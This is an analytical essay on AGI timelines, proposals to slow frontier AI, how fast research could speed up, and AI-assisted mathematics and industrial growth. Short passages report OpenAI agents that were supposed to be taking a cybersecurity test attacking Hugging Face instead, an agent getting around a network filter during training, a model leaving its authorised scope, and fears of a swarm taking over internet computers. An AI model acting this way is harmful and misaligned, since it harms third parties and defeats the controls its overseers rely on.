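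Ord suspects that some of this experience takes calendar time, however clever the AI is. He compares a newly trained superintelligence to a brilliant graduate, whom nobody would put in charge of Apple. Thousands of copies could pool what they learn, but they would still have to wait for a business cycle to happen before they could live through it. He estimates a lag of six months to 20 years before AI performs at a senior level, depending on the job. The lag matters only for definitions of AGI that require such experience, which TED-AI largely doesn't.

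#### Working reliably for a long time

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI and formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, has argued that a language model's mistakes must accumulate. If it has a chance e of going wrong at each step, its chance of completing n steps without a mistake is

(1 − e)^n.

Yann LeCun argues that a language model's errors compound over long tasks. If a model has a 1% chance of error at each of 500 steps, its chance of success is less than 1%. But this calculation assumes that the model never notices a mistake. If it catches and repairs 95% of them, its chance of success rises to about 78%. Models that complete a working week of programming must be doing something like this, so the strong version of LeCun's argument is wrong.

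Karpathy makes a more modest argument, based on his years of work on self-driving cars. A car that drives correctly 90% of the time makes a good demonstration. Getting from 90% to 99% takes about as much work as reaching 90% did, and so does each further nine. It would be strong evidence against him if the 99% time horizon on real work grew as fast as the 50% horizon. OpenAI's data on its own research tasks fit his view better, since the 80% horizon hardly grew while the 50% horizon grew quickly.

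#### Dealing with the physical world

In 2022 LeCun said that no text explains that if you push a table, an object on it moves too, so even a "GPT-5000" would never learn this. Within a year, GPT-4 correctly answered a question about it.

LeCun could reply that describing a table isn't the same as handling one. He favours systems that learn to predict what will happen in the world, and in September 2026 Alliancy, a French business magazine, quoted him calling language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence. But in 2025 he said AGI might take several years rather than decades, so someone can reject the present approach and still expect AGI fairly soon.

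A good test of dexterity would be whether a robot can assemble IKEA furniture it has never seen, which most people can do. The most striking results of 2026, in mathematics, programming and hacking, came from AI working through a computer, so they are little evidence about dexterity either way. A lack of dexterity wouldn't delay a SAR, or AGI defined by desk work, but it would delay the automation of factories and the system in Metaculus' harder question, which has to assemble a model car.

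### Same evidence, 10 years or 30

The furniture test comes from Matthew Barnett, who debated AI timelines with his colleague Ege Erdil in a podcast that Epoch AI released in 2025. Barnett's median estimate was that economic growth would exceed 5% a year for a couple of years running in 10 to 15 years, while Erdil's was about 35 years. Erdil estimated that AI able to do any job that people could do remotely was about 30 years away.

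Barnett and Erdil agreed about much of the evidence. Both thought most of AI's economic value would come from ordinary work rather than from artificial geniuses, and both had seen AI fail at simple things. Barnett had watched an AI agent go in circles on a website because it couldn't find the way to the next page. Erdil pointed out that Claude took about 72 hours to get out of a cave in a Pokémon game, although it could have told a human player what to do.

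Erdil thinks such failures show that *agency*, the ability to carry out a plan and adapt it as things change, is much harder for AI than mathematics. He bases this partly on Moravec's paradox, the observation that machines are often bad at what people find easy. Chess programs needed roughly 100,000 times more computing power and software efficiency to get from club level to world champion level. Human brains differ far less than that in size or energy use, so evolution can't have refined them much for chess. People's abilities differ much less in running or using a fork than in chess, which suggests that evolution has refined those abilities thoroughly and that engineers will find them harder to match.

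He accepts that there are counterexamples, and conversation is an awkward one. Nearly everybody can converse, yet AI learned to do so before it learned advanced mathematics.

The gap between the two men depends heavily on how many difficult abilities AI still lacks. Over the previous decade, the computation used to train leading models had grown by about nine powers of ten, and AI had mastered games, language and much of mathematical reasoning. That is roughly one major ability for every thousandfold increase. At fourfold growth a year, the next thousandfold increase takes five years. If growth then slows to 50% a year, the one after that takes 17 years. Starting from 2025, somebody who thinks one ability is missing would expect AGI around 2030, while somebody who thinks two are missing would expect it around 2047. The calculation shows how people who disagree only slightly about what AI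 lacks can expect AGI many years apart, though it is too crude to serve as a forecast.

Barnett also asked Erdil why he didn't shorten his timeline further, since recent evidence kept moving it in that direction. A forecaster who can predict which way they will revise their view should revise it now. Erdil replied that he hadn't revised his view often enough to show a bias.

He has more reason to revise it now. He told Barnett that he found revenue the most informative evidence, more so than any mathematics score. In November 2023 he thought leading AI companies might take ten years to earn $30 billion to $100 billion a year. Anthropic alone passed the middle of that range in less than three years.

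In July 2026, OpenAI agents that were supposed to be taking a cybersecurity test attacked the AI company Hugging Face over about three days. METR found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 had joined the attack. The behaviour was alarming, but it required persistence and changes of plan, aspects of agency that Erdil had found lacking. But the attack was a computing task, the kind that AI does best, so it is weaker evidence that AI could run an ordinary business.

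### Slowing down on purpose

The Hugging Face attack helped persuade Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that the industry should slow down. His second reason, given in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), was that AI had begun to speed up its own development. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm could take over computers across the whole internet.

Amodei proposed that each leading company let outside evaluators work inside it with employee-like access. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the pace of progress, and their governments would try to reach agreements with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to letting in outside evaluators, and OpenAI soon did the same.

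Amodei thought that even "an extra year or two" before AI reached critical abilities could greatly reduce the danger, because researchers can now learn so much from studying current models. He was not proposing to stop training. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) also proposed legislation, including speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He still called a pause "both infeasible and undesirable".

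OpenAI has already paused some work. According to its *Path to Astra*, it stopped part of its reinforcement learning for two weeks in August and delayed its largest planned run until the 28th. In September, an agent in a training run got around a network filter and consulted an outside chatbot. OpenAI then paused training and other tool-using work with its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India. Later that month Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in tests.

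The August pauses caused delays of weeks. Shelving a release may not delay AGI at all, because a company can keep a model from customers and still use it for research. Elon Musk endorsed Amodei's call to slow down. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, he said research itself was unlikely to slow but companies could withhold new abilities from the public.

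#### Plan A

The most detailed plan for a long delay is AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, a scenario in which the United States and China agree to prevent an intelligence explosion, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 instead of 2030. AI Futures Project presents the scenario as a recommendation, not a prediction. Thomas Larsen, a co-author, told Axios' *First look* (2026) that the aim was to spread development over "maybe a decade or so, as opposed to just a single year".

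In an interview published by Rodriguez and Cox (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo explained how an international agreement would work. Companies would have to publish their AI research, and each country would regulate its own companies while the others checked compliance. He thinks checking is feasible because about 99% of the relevant computing power is in large data centres that governments could declare. The monitoring equipment would add perhaps 0.1% to 1% to the cost of each new data centre.

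Plan A delays superintelligence more than it delays AGI. AI still matches the top human experts in the mid-2030s, and development then pauses at that level. The economy is already growing by about 85% a year in 2032–33. At roughly that rate, total output would multiply in a decade by as much as it has since Roman times. Even a successful slowdown like this could therefore make the 2020s seem very remote.

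### What would a slowdown need to change the dates?

A slowdown has to limit what companies do internally. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August, suggests requiring companies to use at least 70% of their computing power to serve customers and 25% for safety research that they publish. That would leave 5% for improving their models. If a company now uses half its computing power to improve its models, the rule would cut that amount tenfold. But if its total computing power triples each year, the amount would return to its earlier level in about two years.

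Another suggestion is to let companies use an AI system for AI research only if the system finished training at least nine months earlier. This would have little effect if AI isn't speeding up research much, and a large effect if it is, so people who doubt that an intelligence explosion is coming would have less reason to object.

Any limit on training runs would also have to account for better algorithms. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that the United States and China cap the size of training runs. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year, a fixed cap would allow about 240 times as much effective compute after five years. The agreement would therefore also need the restrictions on dangerous research that the paper proposes.

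If an agreement collapsed, much of the delay could disappear. Kokotajlo warns that companies might return to the race with ten or even a hundred times as much computing power as when they left it. If the deal breaks down, he wants the countries to destroy any data centres built under it.

Many opponents of a slowdown worry most that China might build AGI first if only American companies slow down. The AI Futures Project replies that Chinese companies copy American methods and train on the outputs of American models, so slowing the leaders would slow the followers too. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, also thinks the American lead is large enough to make this risk manageable. That is plausible for a delay of a year or two, but much less so for a decade unless China agrees to slow down too.

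Neither government has shown much enthusiasm. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that President Trump refused to slow down because "whoever wins AI wins", and that Xi Jinping called Amodei's proposal a "Cold War playbook". The two countries have since agreed on a channel for reporting AI incidents, but the agreement does not limit research.

Other critics object to the delay itself, including a commenter on Astral Codex Ten who complained that slowing down would hold back useful inventions and weaken the best answer to problems such as falling birth rates. Amodei's essays lend this objection some support. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases in five to ten years, and his own father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Kokotajlo replies that AI would still transform the world under Plan A, and that he thinks AI is more likely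 than not to turn on people if development continues as it is.

Mowshowitz, by contrast, complains that Amodei's measures are too weak. He says companies have not given evaluators the full access they promised, and that a company could easily write a risk report that satisfies the law without revealing much. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* adds that Anthropic is preparing to sell shares to the public while calling for restraint.

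Plan A may also start too late. Kokotajlo and Rodriguez discussed a president choosing it in 2028 or 2029, but the AI Futures Project now thinks a SAR is likely in 2027. Plan A, or something like it, has only a 5% to 20% chance of happening, according to its authors. Even if the plan ruled out AGI by the end of 2029, those odds would lower a 60% chance of AGI by then only to between 48% and 57%.

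## How could a century of technology be developed in ten years?

According to this argument, AI will take over research in other fields too if nobody slows it down. It could then produce a century's worth of technology in ten years, if a huge increase in thinking can make up for a limited supply of experiments. The increase in thinking is fairly easy to believe, but it is much less clear that thinking can replace experiments, particularly in medicine, where researchers may wait years to learn whether a treatment worked.

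*Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025), a paper by two researchers at Forethought, makes the most detailed case that a century of technology would be developed in ten years. A century of technology here means what people would invent in the next hundred years if research kept growing at its usual rate. The ten years begin soon after AI contributes as much to research as all human researchers combined, whenever that may be.

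### How fast could research effort grow?

Human research effort grows by at most about 4% a year, so it takes at least 18 years or so to double. MacAskill and Moorhouse measure AI research effort as the number of people, working remotely, who would contribute as much to research as all the world's AI. They estimate that this number will grow at least 25-fold a year. Each year companies have about 2.5 times as much computing power for running AI, and AI of a given ability needs about a tenth as much computing power to run, so companies can run about 25 times as much of it.

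The estimate of a tenfold fall in cost is based mainly on prices. In late 2022, OpenAI charged $20 for GPT-3.5 to process a million tokens (pieces of words). Less than three years later, a model that scored higher on the MMLU exam cost about $0.04 for the same amount, a 500-fold fall.

They describe AI research effort as growing 600 times as fast as human effort, because AI effort would rise 25-fold in a year, an increase of 2,400%, while human effort grows 4%. Doubling times make a fairer comparison. AI effort would double every 2.6 months, which is still about 80 times as fast as human effort doubles. If AI matched the world's ten million or so researchers at the start of a year, it would be doing the work of 250 million by the end.

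The argument doesn't depend on growth staying that fast. MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a conservative case, in which electricity shortages stop training runs from growing and AI's self-improvement never takes off, and an aggressive case, in which self-improvement takes off.

| Yearly growth after AI matches human research effort | Conservative | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|
| Computation used for training | None | 2-fold |
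| Efficiency of algorithms | 2.5-fold | 5-fold |
| Computation for running AI | 2-fold | 2.5-fold |
| AI research effort | 5-fold | 25-fold |
| AI research effort over ten years | 10 million-fold | 100 trillion-fold |

A later passage in the paper puts the conservative case at ten billion-fold, but their table and their main calculation both use ten million.

### Why a 50-fold rise isn't enough

At 4% growth a year, research effort rises 50-fold in a century. The same 50-fold rise in ten years would bring less than a century of progress, because it would include only a tenth as many years of work.

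To replay the century at ten times the speed, researchers have to produce ten times as much at each moment as they would have at the matching moment of the slow version. If they never duplicated one another's work, that would take ten times as many of them, and effort would have to end up 10 × 50 = 500 times as high as it began. To allow for duplication, MacAskill and Moorhouse use the same kind of equation that economists apply to AI software, with the exponent λ set at 0.75. Ten times the output then takes

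10^(1/0.75) ≈ 21.5

times the effort. They let effort jump by that factor at the start and then grow by 40% a year, ten times the usual rate:

21.5 × 1.4^10 ≈ 620.

This gives their figure of about 600, which is too low because ten years of 4% growth compound to 48%, not 40%. With 48%, effort rises 50-fold after the jump, as it does in the slow century, and the figure becomes about 1,100. If effort climbs steadily instead of jumping at the start, it must rise about 2,600-fold under the same equation. MacAskill and Moorhouse later use a round 1,000.

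Their conservative case exceeds any of these figures by a factor of thousands, yet they calculate that it would bring only a little over 300 years of progress, and solving their equation directly gives about 280. The excess adds so little progress because ideas get harder to find. With their settings, doubling the productivity of the whole economy takes about nine times as much research effort. By the same method as before, two centuries of progress in a decade would need a rise of about 140,000-fold, and three centuries about 12 million-fold.

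The Roman comparison is equivalent to about 133 years of growth at 2%. A century of technology in a decade would therefore fall somewhat short of it, even if people turned inventions into output ten times as fast as they do now. The conservative case would go well beyond it.

There is good reason to distrust the larger figures, though. Ten million researchers multiplied by ten million is a hundred trillion, but economists estimated the equation's settings from a period in which the effective number of researchers rose only about 20-fold. Nobody knows whether the equation still holds so far outside that range.

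### Do the 2025 rates still hold?

MacAskill and Moorhouse's estimate of the growth in computing power holds up well. They estimate that a dollar buys about 1.35 times as much computation each year. Combined with the 77% rise in spending that the largest technology companies planned for 2026, this gives 2.4-fold growth, close to their estimate of 2.5-fold. The world's supply of AI chips has been growing slightly faster than that.

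The tenfold fall in running costs is much less certain. It refers to the cost of reaching a fixed score on a multiple-choice exam, and a small, cheap model can match a larger one's score while being a worse researcher. MacAskill and Moorhouse also argue in a note that halving a language model's running cost takes about four times as much effective training compute. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, running costs would then fall only about threefold a year, and AI research effort would grow about 8-fold a year instead of 25-fold.

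Even 8-fold is faster than their conservative case. A harder test is to suppose that AI matches human researchers only after the investment boom has ended, when computing power and algorithms each improve by 50% a year. Research effort would then grow 2.25-fold a year, or about 3,300-fold in a decade, which by their equation is just enough for a century of progress. So the argument can still hold if AI progress slows a lot, as long as research consists entirely of thinking.

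### What if experiments set the pace?

Research requires physical work and equipment as well as thinking. MacAskill and Moorhouse try a version of the equation in which thinking supplies 70% of research and physical work and equipment supply the other 30%, roughly the split in American research spending. They calculate that if laboratories don't grow at all, thinking has to increase about 10,000-fold to produce a century of technology in a decade. Even their conservative case provides a thousand times that increase.

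But this version assumes that enough thinking can make up for any shortage of laboratories. In the terms used earlier for AI research, it assumes σ = 1, where σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is 0.5 and laboratories stay fixed, even unlimited thinking could make technology advance only about two and a half times as fast.

In a note, MacAskill and Moorhouse include another version, which they credit to Phil Trammell. Researchers first do all the work they can in parallel. The rest has to happen in order, because each experiment depends on the result of the last. Every tenfold increase in effort then adds a fixed amount to the pace of progress instead of multiplying it. Ten million times the effort makes progress only 13 times as fast, even if ideas never get harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade then "no longer seems clear".

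The case for a century of technological progress in ten years is weaker than its proponents suggest, because research effort reaches ten million times its starting level only at the end of the decade. If effort grows fivefold a year, progress over the decade averages about seven times its normal pace, which gives 70 years of progress.

The table applies each version to three rates of growth in research effort. The figures are years of normal progress in a decade.

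| Growth in research effort | Only thinking matters | Laboratories supply 30% and don't grow | Experiments wait for one another |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.25-fold a year | 105 | 60 | 40 |
| 5-fold a year (conservative) | 280 | 170 | 70 |
| 25-fold a year (aggressive) | 670 | 440 | 130 |

The last column is optimistic because it does not account for the growing difficulty of finding ideas. In the conservative case, our assumption about experiments matters more than whether AI research effort grows 5-fold or 2.25-fold a year. It is also the assumption with the least evidence.

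#### A medicine that takes no time to discover

Suppose a new medicine now takes 12 years: five in the laboratory, six in human trials and one with the regulator. AI makes the laboratory work instant and changes nothing else. Patients then get the medicine after seven years, so the process is 1.7 times as fast. Further gains in intelligence can't speed it up unless they shorten the trials or the review.

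AI could increase the number of new medicines much more than it speeds up the development of each one. Asimov Press' *AI Won't Automatically Accelerate Clinical Trials* reports that only about 10% of the drugs that enter trials succeed. If AI chose drugs well enough to raise this to 50%, every 100 drugs tested would yield 50 medicines instead of 10, even if the trials took just as long. Companies could also run more trials at once, if they could find the patients, doctors and money.

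All those medicines would still belong to one generation. If researchers need the results of one set of trials to design the next set of drugs, a decade has room for only one complete round of seven years, compared with ten rounds of one year each. According to Asimov Press, AI needs detailed data from people, especially from small early studies, before it can propose good drugs, which suggests that these rounds matter.

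Regulators also add delays. In 2020 the US Food and Drug Administration met to consider the Pfizer-BioNTech COVID vaccine almost a month after the trial results came out. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that the delay was partly due to a rule requiring 15 days' public notice of such meetings. A month adds little to a 12-year process, but it would add a third to one that otherwise took three months.

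#### Better experiments and simulations

MacAskill and Moorhouse reply that AI would make each experiment far more useful. If laboratories are scarce, it would be worth having AI do the equivalent of millions of years of human work to design the best possible experiments and analyse the results. Today's researchers could run experiments under AI's direction until robots could take over. AI could also reanalyse old data and simulate some experiments instead of running them, such as tests of how a drug moves through the body or how a new material behaves.

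Their most impressive example is AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system that predicts the shapes of proteins. They estimate that laboratories would have needed 80 years to produce what it produced in one year. But AlphaFold learned from shapes that laboratories had spent decades measuring. Nobody has comparable data on how sick people respond to drugs that don't exist yet, so we can't assume a simulated trial would work as well.

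The reply about better design is stronger, because so many experiments today are uninformative. If nine trials in ten fail, better design could produce up to ten times as many successes without making any trial shorter. After that, AI would have to shorten the trials or run more of them.

### How fast could biology go?

In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, Amodei predicts that AI will bring 50 to 100 years of progress in biology and medicine in 5 to 10 years. That period begins once "powerful AI", Anthropic's Nobel-level milestone, is running as millions of copies. This is the same tenfold speed-up as a century of progress in a decade, but MacAskill and Moorhouse expect drug development to be one of the slower fields.

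Amodei, a former biologist, thinks that about one major discovery a year, usually a new tool such as genome sequencing, drives more than half of all progress in biology. The same few people often make several of these discoveries, which suggests that skill matters more than long experiments or luck. Many discoveries could also have come much earlier. Biologists had known about CRISPR, part of the bacterial immune system, since the 1980s, but took another 25 years to realise that they could use it to edit genes. More and better researchers might therefore find such tools ten times as fast.

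He doesn't expect them to do it a hundred times as fast, because some discoveries depend on earlier ones, and cells and animals take time to grow. Scientists also have to design and build equipment, and their first attempts often fail. He is "very skeptical" that AI could fit 100 years of progress into one year, but he is open to 1,000 years in five to ten, since a huge number of projects could run side by side. The two views are compatible if each project takes a minimum amount of time but almost any number can run at once.

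Amodei also thinks that trials are slow largely because most new drugs barely work. Drugs with larger effects can be tested on fewer patients. If half of the patients with some disease die within a year, a trial of a drug that cuts this to 45% needs about 3,100 patients by the usual statistical standards, while a trial of one that cuts it to 10% needs about 40. Regulators also move faster when a drug clearly works. They approved COVID vaccines in nine months, and Amodei thinks two would have been enough. He expects a very good drug to take about a year from start to finish.

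A one-year trial can't detect harm that takes five years to appear. Anti-ageing drugs are an extreme case, and Amodei accepts that researchers would need measurable early signs of ageing to avoid waiting decades for people to grow old.

His evidence is mostly about the discovery of tools, which take a long time to become treatments. Scientists showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen pieces of DNA, but regulators didn't approve a treatment based on it until late 2023. If that process took five years instead of eleven, most of the tools that AI discovered in the second half of a decade would still not have helped any patients by the end of it. His estimate is therefore easier to believe for biological knowledge than for available treatments. He also runs a company that sells AI, although he takes the limits on its speed more seriously than many enthusiasts do.

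### Mathematics as a first test

MacAskill and Moorhouse also respond to the problem of experiments by arguing that average progress isn't limited by the slowest field. Even with no progress in medicine, they argue, enough progress in mathematics, computer science and other fields that rely on reasoning or simulation could add up to a century's worth. They acknowledge that this oversimplifies the economics, because a field that becomes very productive can shrink as a share of the economy.

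But it does imply that mathematics should speed up before fields that depend on experiments. The autumn of 2026 was an early test of this prediction.

OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced in September that an internal system had answered a question open for about 90 years by showing that the equations for moving fluids can break down. Willison (2026), in a piece with the same title, quotes the company's account that its agents found the proof in about 88 hours, and that turning it into a form a computer could check took another 17.

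In October, OpenAI released 722 math manuscripts generated by an unreleased AI model, covering 372 groups of results. The model had attempted about 4,000 problems, and each result took about as much computing power as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, according to Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*.

Then on 20 November, Levent Alpöge, the Anthropic mathematician who had been working with Claude, released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis. The hypothesis dates from 1859 and concerns where a certain function equals zero. The locations of those zeros determine how far the prime numbers can stray from their average spacing.

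#### How much checking have the results had?

Alpöge published his proof as about 17 million lines of Lean, a programming language for mathematical arguments. A small program called a kernel checks each step and rejects any that doesn't follow from the rules. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that programmers have written versions of the kernel in several languages, so a bug in one is unlikely to appear in the others. People still have to check that the statement the code proves is the famous problem and not an easier one that looks like it.

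The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified the proof the next day. Members confirmed that Alpöge had proved exactly the version of the hypothesis in Lean's standard library, which experts had already examined. Dozens of people had run the code without errors, and several independent checkers had accepted it.

Rubinstein (2026) reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* that his own checks at the University of Waterloo found no hidden assumptions. On 25 November, an Anthropic team posted a version of the proof that was only about 76,000 lines long, and it passed his checks the next day.

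The proof is therefore almost certainly correct, but it isn't yet officially a solution. The Clay Mathematics Institute, which offers $1 million for a solution, still listed the problem as unsolved on 22 November, according to unwire.hk's *黎曼猜想證明獲 Lean 社群正式認證 Claude 協助破解 167 年數學難題* (2026). The institute's rules require that a proof be published, that at least two more years pass, and that mathematicians generally accept it.

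People also don't understand the proof yet. Rubinstein's draft explanation runs to 265 pages and still relies on 13 statements that it doesn't prove. Alpöge has admitted he is not yet expert in the parts Claude worked out, according to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems*.

The other results have had less checking:

- OpenAI published a Lean version of its September proof about fluids. Mathematicians thought the proof appeared correct but had not fully vetted it by 20 November, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic researcher claims Claude helped solve 167-year-old maths mystery*.
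- OpenAI withdrew three of the October manuscripts within a day because of errors, as Retraction Watch's *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts* (2026) reported, and revised 14 more. It had published about half of the results without full verification, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*.
- One of the October results is a special case of the Hodge conjecture, another famous problem. Nobody had finished checking that proof by late November, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026).
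- Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University announced a stronger result about fluids on the same day as the Riemann proof. Shortly afterwards, Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations* reported that nobody outside their team had checked it.
- On 23 November OpenAI and Anthropic separately published proofs that certain formulas, though easy to write down, have no efficient method of calculation. Three independent checkers accepted Anthropic's proof, but there was no public record of a full review by mathematicians, according to Root.cz's *OpenAI a Anthropic předložily důkazy 47 let staré hypotézy VP ≠ VNP* (2026).

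#### What the results tell us about speed

Mathematics has sped up greatly, as the prediction implied. Mathematicians solved only one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems between 2000 and the summer of 2026, and AI has since helped produce proofs for two more within eleven weeks. But that doesn't establish a new steady rate, because a much better tool may solve every problem within its reach almost at once and leave the rest for an even better one. In October, OpenAI's model produced about one publishable group of results for every eleven problems it tried.

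It is also hard to say how much time AI saved. The mathematician Terence Tao had recently guessed that an AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis might come in 2050, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem*. But Alessandro Maria Masullo had already written a 900-page draft proof without AI and shared it with other mathematicians, who are still working through it. AI may have saved decades if that draft is wrong, but it brought the answer forward by only a few months if the draft is right.

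Understanding now seems to be the slow part. According to 72news.ru, the number theorist Dongryul Kim said that the Hodge result had simplified his work, but that he didn't know whether anyone understood the proof. So mathematicians can use results they don't understand, at least for a while. Without that understanding, people may find it harder to choose good new questions, although AI might learn to choose them too.

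None of this shows whether biology can also go ten times as fast, because a computer can check a mathematical answer without waiting for anything to grow. The progress in mathematics also hasn't yet produced much new technology. Mathematicians had assumed for decades that the Riemann hypothesis was true, so its proof gives engineers little they can use.

Two results that OpenAI published on 24 November are more promising. They concern faster ways to multiply large tables of numbers, which takes up most of the computation in AI, and to break signals into frequencies, which phones and medical scanners do constantly. OpenAI has put the main claims into Lean. But Root.cz points out that their practical value will depend on how efficiently they run on real hardware. Some earlier methods for multiplying such tables save time only on tables far larger than anyone uses.

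## How fast could factories, robots and the economy grow?

If machines could do nearly all the world's work, industry could probably double its output every year or two, even with today's production methods. The first doubling would take longer, because the world has few useful robots and makes few of the machines that build factories. The most detailed estimate is that energy production, a rough guide to the size of the economy, would rise fivefold to sixteenfold in the first decade. Most economists expect far less growth, mainly because they don't expect machines to take over nearly all the work so soon.

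New designs change little until somebody builds them. Suppose AI designs a much better power station. If power stations last 40 years and companies replace them only when they wear out, three-quarters of the old ones would still be running after ten years. To change faster, a country has to build much more than it does now, and that takes steel, machine tools, electricity and workers.

### From human hands to robot factories

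In *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), Forethought researchers Davidson and Hadshar expect production to expand in three stages. First, AI directs human workers. For example, an untrained person with a camera and an earpiece could wire a building while an AI watched and gave instructions. Next, robots replace the workers, and automatic factories, mines and power stations make more of themselves. In the last stage, extremely small machines build things close to the limits of physics.

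Davidson and Hadshar argue that the first stage could raise physical output tenfold within a few years. At 2% annual growth, a tenfold increase takes 116 years. The number of workers would hardly change and new equipment would take time to build, so most of the increase would have to come from better methods. Relying on better methods for so much seems the weakest part of their argument, at least until somebody shows gains of that size in a real factory.

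For the second stage, they estimate that the robots and factories could copy themselves about once a year with current physical technology. The *doubling time* of such a system is how long it takes to make a second set of everything in it, while also replacing what wears out. For example, a hypothetical system with $100 billion of equipment makes $80 billion of new equipment a year. Replacing worn-out machines uses $10 billion, so the system grows by 70% a year and doubles in 1.3 years. If people take half of the output, only $30 billion is left for growth, and doubling takes 2.6 years.

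Damon Binder, a researcher at Coefficient Giving, estimated realistic growth rates in *The AI Industrial Explosion*. He used American government tables that record what each of about 400 industries buys from the others. Machinery needs steel, for instance, and steel needs ore, coal and electricity. He added data on how much equipment each industry owns and how fast it wears out, then calculated the fastest rate at which all the industries could grow together.

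The table shows his results for factories that run day and night, with realistic stops for maintenance. Each row adds another cost to the ones above it.

| What the estimate includes | Growth a year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Free robot labour | 134% | 0.8 years |
| The cost of robots and computers | 120% | 0.9 years |
| More expensive mining and energy | 101% | 1.0 years |
| Delays in building and installing equipment | 80% | 1.2 years |
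| People consuming part of the output | 38% | 2.2 years |

Robots make little difference to the result. Binder assumes a robot costs $30,000 to make, since it needs much the same parts as a car. A robot working around the clock in place of people paid $30 an hour would earn that back in six weeks. Robots and data centres together would make up only about 2% of output, while machinery's share would rise from 1% to 17%.

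Growth could be faster than this, because Binder assumes no new technology. The third part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* points out that a mine without people needs no offices, driver's cabs or payroll department. Growth could also be slower, because tables of whole industries can hide a shortage of one small but essential product. One reader objected that chip factories might be too complicated to double every year. Binder replied that chips are a small part of the equipment an automated economy needs, but admitted that he hadn't studied the problem in detail.

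#### The first ten years

Today's economy can't start growing at these rates at once because it produces a lot of haircuts and houses but relatively few machine tools. The second part of *The AI Industrial Explosion* models the shift in production under the constraint that no one's consumption falls. Binder tracks energy production because everything needs energy and power stations are slow to build.

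If people reinvest half of the economy's output and new equipment takes six months to build, energy production doubles in 4.3 years and again in another 2.3. Binder estimates that an economy that reinvests half its output eventually doubles every 20 months. If energy production grew at that pace after its first two doublings, it would be about 16 times its original level after ten years. If people reinvest only 30%, energy production takes 8.5 years to quadruple and reaches about five or six times its original level after ten years.

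In this model, output per person can rise about 14-fold, as it has since Roman times, but only if people save a great deal. The model also begins when machines can already do every job, including the manual ones, whereas the first AGI might be able to do only desk work.

### How good are robots now?

The world made about 16,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and most of them can't do much useful work. Buyers mainly want them for research or publicity, according to *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a report for Epoch AI. Production has been doubling every six months, but fast growth is easier from such a small base. Factories bought about 570,000 robotic arms in the same year, and that market doubles only every eight years.

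Binder (2026) writes in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* that robots can now fold laundry and assemble cardboard boxes using ordinary cameras and simple grippers. A child-sized humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree costs about $13,500.

Binder thinks robots are limited more by their intelligence than by their bodies. People have used remote-controlled arms to handle radioactive material since the late 1940s and now use them for surgery, so machines can do skilled work when controlled competently. He argues that an AI able to do every remote job would also have the skills to control these machines. This is plausible for slow, careful work but less convincing for work that depends on touch and quick reactions, which Moravec's paradox suggests would be harder for AI.

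Even with perfect software, robots would be in short supply. Denain and Rivière imagine that robots become able to do most manual work at the end of 2027 and that money is no obstacle. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China and two years or more in most Western countries. The scarcest parts are precision reducers, the gears that let a small motor move a heavy limb. Manufacturers currently make enough for about 500,000 humanoids a year, if none are used for anything else.

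They conclude that the world could clearly be making 1.5 to 3 million humanoids a year by the end of 2030, and plausibly 5 to 10 million. Ten million robots working day and night would work about as many hours as 44 million people, or little more than 1% of the world's workforce. In Binder's model, there are over 20 million robots about four years after full automation, which roughly agrees with the upper end of this range.

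Denain and Rivière assume that people run the expansion and that robots do little to help build other robots. Both assumptions could make their estimates too low. But production has rarely grown so quickly, even in an emergency. American production of fighter planes grew 2.8-fold a year during the Second World War, after the government converted whole car factories. Building a synthetic rubber industry from almost nothing still took four years, despite similar urgency.

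### Why replacing workers matters so much

Machines have made people richer for more than two centuries without causing an industrial explosion. In standard economics, this is because they still need people to work with them. A simple version for the whole economy is

output = A × K^0.3 × L^0.7,

where K is machines and buildings, L is labour and A is technology. If K doubles and L stays the same, output rises only 23%. Each further doubling of K brings another 23%, while the cost of maintaining the machines doubles every time. Eventually maintenance uses up everything that people save.

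If AI and robots can do people's work, companies can buy more labour (L) as well as more capital (K). Doubling both doubles output, which pays for twice as many machines and AI workers in the next round. Growth can then continue without any new ideas.

New ideas make the effect stronger. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) argues that AI workers could restart an old loop in which more output supported more people, who came up with more ideas, which raised output again. Falling birth rates had broken that loop. Davidson defined explosive growth as more than 30% a year and tentatively gave it a 30% chance of happening this century.

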